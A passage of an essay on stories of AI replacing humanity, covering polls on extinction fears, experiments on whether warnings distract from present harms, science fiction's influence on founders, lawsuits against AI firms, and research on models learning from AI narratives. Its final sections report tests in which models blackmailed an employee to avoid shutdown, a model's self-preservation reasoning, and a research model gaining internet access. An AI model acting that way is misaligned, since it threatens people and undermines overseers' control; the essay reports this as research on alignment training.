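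None of these writers sets out to refute the forecasts of extinction. Critics can complain more narrowly that talk of everyone's death draws attention away from people whom automated systems already harm. Cave and Dihal make a similar point about jobs, arguing that the debate dwells on White middle-class professionals when marginalised groups are likely to fare worse. But an argument about priorities needs evidence that attention to one concern reduces attention to the other, and it doesn't change how great the danger of extinction is.

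The criticism is much stronger against people who welcome replacement, because their case depends on the word "humanity". Bernal wrote of "the humanity that counts", and broad definitions of humanity allow the species to die while "humanity" carries on. Wynter's history shows that powerful people have defined humanity in their own image before, often using reason or intelligence as the test, and that those who failed it lost their land, their freedom or their lives. A successionist who uses the same test should explain to everyone else who chose it and what happens to those who refuse.

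People who want to prevent extinction also face a version of this question. In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, *Homo sapiens* is safe, but a small committee is left in charge, so a few people once again decide what is good for the human race.

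## Do stories of replacement affect people, policy and AI systems?

Critics of stories about AI usually agree with the people who tell them that the stories matter. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026), which examines nonfiction accounts of AI, holds that they "will eventually unfold concrete material consequences" for politics and society. That may be true, but it is much easier to show that a story is popular than that it changed what anyone did. The best evidence concerns AI systems, because researchers can train a model on a set of stories and compare it with one trained without them. They can also run short experiments on the public, but not on company founders, who are the subject of the boldest claims.

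### What the public fears

In a British survey that Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal published in 2019, a quarter of respondents thought that AI meant robots. The researchers described eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four frightening. Only two of them, in which AI makes life easier or longer, caused more excitement than concern.

More recent polls, mostly American, ask about extinction directly. YouGov asked 20,810 adults in 2023. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is based on about 1,200 adults in late September. ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos asked about several risks in October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI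 is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| Poll | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | How concerned are you that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth"? | 46 per cent very or somewhat concerned |
| *The Argument*, June 2026 | How likely is humanity to go extinct because of AI? | 27 per cent likely |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned are you about a threat to human survival? | 73 per cent concerned |
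| ABC, *Post* and Ipsos, October 2026 | How high is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | 33 per cent high |

The answers range from 27 to 73 per cent within a few months, probably mostly because the questions were worded differently. People can be concerned about something they think is unlikely. The 2023 figure and Quinnipiac's come from different questions, so the difference between them does not show a surge in fear.

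YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. Party politics is a likelier explanation for this difference than films, which were available to both groups. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and resisted regulation.

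General unease follows a different pattern. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022 and the one-sentence statement on extinction came out in May 2023, so the figures can't separate the effect of using the technology from that of the warnings. Since then the share has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent, although the warnings have grown louder.

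People worry more about other AI risks than about extinction. In the October poll, 73 per cent of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 per cent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 62 per cent saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without it. That last concern, which resembles the dependence on machines in Forster's *The Machine Stops*, is nearly twice as common as concern about extinction by an AI like Skynet.

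It is also unclear how firmly people hold these beliefs. In *The Argument*'s poll only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high. These voters may feel helpless, or they may be expressing a mood. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* covers a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults from October 2025, in which 61 per cent also thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence". If most respondents thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, at least a tenth must have thought both outcomes likely. A machine could kill everyone without being cleverer than people, as the claws in Philip K. Dick's story nearly do, but few respondents can have had this in mind.

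None of these polls shows where the fear comes from. An interview with a truck driver from rural Minnesota, published alongside an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center, suggests what part a film can play. His biggest worry was losing his job, and he could easily picture a column of driverless trucks on the interstate day and night. Then he mentioned *The Terminator* and said that people make the connection at once. The film gave him a way to talk about AI, but he would have had a reason to fear it without the film.

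### Do warnings crowd out other worries?

Many critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read randomly assigned news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms such as bias, or about its benefits, and then said how worried they were about a range of risks.

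People who read the catastrophic headlines became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Every group worried more about present harms than about extinction. The University of Zurich quotes Gilardi as saying that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'". Hoes referred to "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result. The LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* objects to the phrase but notes that any bias she had would have run against the finding she reported.

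This is good evidence that warnings can change what people feel, and that worrying about one danger doesn't make people worry less about another. It is weaker evidence about politics. Participants read a few headlines and answered straight away, so the experiments can't show what years of such headlines would do. Legislatures also have limited time, and a committee can't spend the same day on both superintelligence and biased software. Fully testing the critics' claim would require studying hearings, budgets and newspaper space.

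Some campaigners think warnings of extinction are a poor way to mobilise the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that these warnings have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't place themselves in the story. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Several of them work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they have practical experience but also a strategy to promote. Their conclusion is consistent with the finding that some voters think extinction is likely but rank other issues higher.

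### Did stories shape the people who build AI?

The science fiction writer Charles Stross made the best-known accusation in 2023. In Scientific American's *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction*, he wrote that today's billionaires had grown up on classic science fiction and were building a future of "dystopian novels mistaken for instruction manuals". Boucher and McAvan (2026) take up the charge in the journal *tripleC* and ask which author has most influenced the heads of AI companies, which they say needs "some sleuthing" to answer. Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025) makes a similar case about dreams of endless growth in space. The Science News review *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed* describes a vision in which superintelligent machines meet people's every need. Programmable Mutter's *We need to escape the Gernsback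 Continuum* develops Becker's argument and complains that outdated science fiction is "hobbling our dreams".

*Culture in the Code* (2026) goes further back, to Talos, the bronze giant of Greek myth. It suggests that the old choice between an obedient artificial servant and a rebellious one "may explain" why some people now fear AI while others want to speed up its development. It also claims that both sides accept human-level AI as inevitable. This is not true of Yudkowsky and Soares, who are campaigning for a halt because they think people can still prevent it.

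Most writing on billionaires and science fiction shows only that they read it, which is easy to establish for technology leaders. Elon Musk named two of SpaceX's landing platforms after spaceships in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent machines run a rich society where humans live in comfort. But a ship's name is weak evidence of why someone founded a company. To prove influence, a historian would need documents from the time showing that the person knew the story before making the decision and gave it as a reason, as well as some reason to think they would otherwise have decided differently.

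Musk's quarrel with Larry Page over "speciesism" comes closer to showing an effect. Musk has said that it was one of the reasons he helped to found OpenAI in 2015. If so, Page's enthusiasm for replacement helped lead Musk to fund a rival laboratory. But Musk gave this account years later, after falling out with OpenAI, and it makes him look good.

Geraci, who traced hopes for intelligent machines to ancient apocalypses, also argued that such promises brought roboticists prestige and helped them win research money. He could point to official American reports that repeated the promises, and to Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped set up in California in 2008. The university is a fair example because it was founded because of the prophecy. His argument is weaker for ordinary grants, since many of the roboticists he interviewed at Carnegie Mellon had never discussed Moravec's claims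 but still received funding. Funding agency records that listed machine immortality as a reason for a grant would be better evidence than a bestselling book.

A better-documented case involves people who warn about AI. According to the magazine Arc, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, spoke in 2010 at the Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky organised. At a party in Peter Thiel's townhouse, Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, who invested $2.25 million and became the company's first major backer. Google later bought DeepMind for at least $400 million. Sam Altman has joked that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to speed up human-level AI.

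Belief in a coming Singularity had brought these people together, so the story helped DeepMind raise money. That doesn't show that Thiel invested because he believed it. He had already made a fortune from Facebook, which had nothing to do with the Singularity. DeepMind might also have found another investor.

### In court and in politics

On 12 November 2026 four American nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. Their complaint cites remarks by the companies' own leaders, including Musk and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, about the destruction of civilisation, according to the Hindustan Times article *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Amodei had said there was a one in four chance of things going "really, really badly", according to *Advocacy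 groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News. The nonprofits also object that no other industry is allowed to treat unsafe products, "much less ones that could kill us all", as inevitable. Vinge and Sutton had argued that such products were inevitable.

The quotations are useful to the lawyers because a company can hardly dismiss its own chief executive's words as science fiction. The legal argument doesn't depend on them alone, since the nonprofits also cite past incidents, including attacks by AI models on government websites. They are suing under California's unfair competition law and say they have had to divert money from other work, probably because that law requires private plaintiffs to show a loss of their own. The full title of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026)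 mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks but not extinction. No court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims when Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) appeared on 13 November.

Other plaintiffs have made similar demands on different grounds. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to children, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want a court to forbid OpenAI to develop self-improving models, the kind of machine Good speculated about in 1965, unless it can ensure that the models share human values.

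OpenAI temporarily stopped training its most capable models that autumn, and told reporters so after Florida's request. The company said it stopped because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. People had warned of such an escape for decades, and the warnings may have helped engineers recognise the danger, but the company made its decision after an actual incident.

In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, used the phrase "intelligence explosion". It warned that in such an explosion AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) cites the China specialist Matt Sheehan, who calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that the essay doesn't call for slowing down, that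 some may read it as the journal's own opinion, and that some Chinese readers understand "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

Four days after the essay came out, Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short record of their meeting offers little evidence that the essay influenced the agreement, and officials must have prepared the talks before the essay appeared. It is easier to trace how such warnings reach China. Axios reported on 8 September that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. By 10 September, Guangming Online was carrying a Chinese version from the *Global Times*, which David Cowhig (2026) has translated. Chinese officials can therefore read American forecasts within days, though this doesn't mean they act on them.

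American legislators also quote the forecasts to support their demands. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders cited Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a ban on superintelligence. They were responding to Alexander Wang, Meta's head of AI, who had written that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people should not accept a "handover" of society to it. The word "handover" comes from the old story of replacement. Wang used it after an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859.

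### Models that have read the stories

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across billions of pages. Those pages include *R.U.R.*, summaries of *The Terminator* and the arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Developers then train the model to answer as an AI assistant. The model may base its behavior in that role on descriptions of AIs in its training text, and if most of those AIs are treacherous, it may behave treacherously. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*.

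*The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) proposes that models pick up the habits of human storytelling in general, such as building a conflict towards a climax. It also discusses an experiment in which models played villains less faithfully than heroes, and suggests that this is because well-meaning characters dominate human writing. If that is right, human writing should also teach models a good deal of decency.

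Anthropic made famous the idea that stories about AI can influence how AI systems behave. In 2025 it published tests in which models from several companies read an invented firm's emails and learned that an employee was about to shut them down and was having an affair. In many cases, the models threatened to expose him. Anthropic later blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", in a post quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*.

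The research behind that post, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious, saying that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. The researchers found that the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were then playing a stock character. When they trained models on documents about the company's principles, mixed with new stories about admirable AIs, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories did not mention blackmail.

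This shows that good stories can help, but not that hostile stories caused the behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues did about as well with a small set of conversations in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma. The conversations contained no wicked or virtuous robots, yet they cut harmful choices in three such tests from 22 per cent to almost none. To test whether hostile stories were the cause, researchers would have to train a model without them.

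In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a small model from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), changing only the text about AI. One version was trained on ordinary web pages. Another was trained on pages filtered to remove most discussion of AI, along with sinister machines such as HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The last two were trained on the ordinary pages with about 1 per cent invented documents added, which showed AIs under pressure behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

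The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of them harmful. In one situation, taken from *AI 2027*, the model designs its own successor and must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers or to the model's own values. The invented documents covered the situations drawn from articles, but not those drawn from textbooks.

| Text about AI in training | Harmful choices, article questions | Harmful choices, textbook questions |
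|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages | 45 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9 per cent | 6 per cent |

The extra bad examples had little effect, and none on the textbook questions. A model choosing at random would score 50 per cent, so the score of 51 may reflect confusion as much as a tendency to choose harm. Removing the discussion of AI made a clearer difference, which suggests that existing writing about AI does make models more likely to choose harmful actions. But the filter removed research papers as well as films, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from fiction. The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it lasted through further training that taught the models to be helpful. After that training,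 the ordinary model still chose the harmful action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model given good examples.

Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models are far weaker than commercial ones and that multiple-choice questions are a crude measure of behaviour. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini. One copy of the model was trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, another on as many about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then had long reasoning training, with no safety training. On the multiple-choice questions they ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. In realistic conversations, the first two copies behaved as well as the third or better, and on one test the copy trained on documents about badly behaved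 AIs did best. When carrying out tasks, the copies did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI's researchers suspect that any training on the subject made the models more alert to it.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily further training can undo the effects of such reading. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers of trading ships who follow a charter of fair rules, even when another ship would be cheaper. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the highest profit pointed to the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the examples to favour profit, the rate fell to 13 per cent, though the model's answers to questions about the charter were still favourable. The experiment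 was about shipping, not AI replacing humanity, but it suggests that a few examples of how to act can outweigh a large number of stories.

Some people are producing stories meant to give AI models a better character. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Aaron Silverbook describes 5,000 computer-generated novels about a friendly and helpful AI. The project is called Hyperstition, a word from Nick Land's circle in the 1990s for fictions that make themselves real. *Special Persona Training* reports a later experiment that trained a model on half a billion tokens of stories about angelic beings and told it that it was one of them. The results were mildly positive, but Silverbook became more pessimistic about using fiction to form a model's character. He thought simpler, more repetitive material might work better, as it does for babies.

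The blackmail tests don't show whether models work out for themselves that being shut down would thwart their goals, or copy the idea from their training texts. One model quoted by Kutasov and colleagues reasoned that its goal was to serve American interests and that being decommissioned "would end my ability to do so". Bostrom had predicted that a machine with almost any goal would reason like this, but the model may have copied the reasoning from the many texts, including Bostrom's, that describe an AI thinking this way. Researchers could test this by removing all such texts from a capable model's training data and seeing whether it still reasoned this way. Tice and colleagues' filtered model is too weak for that test.
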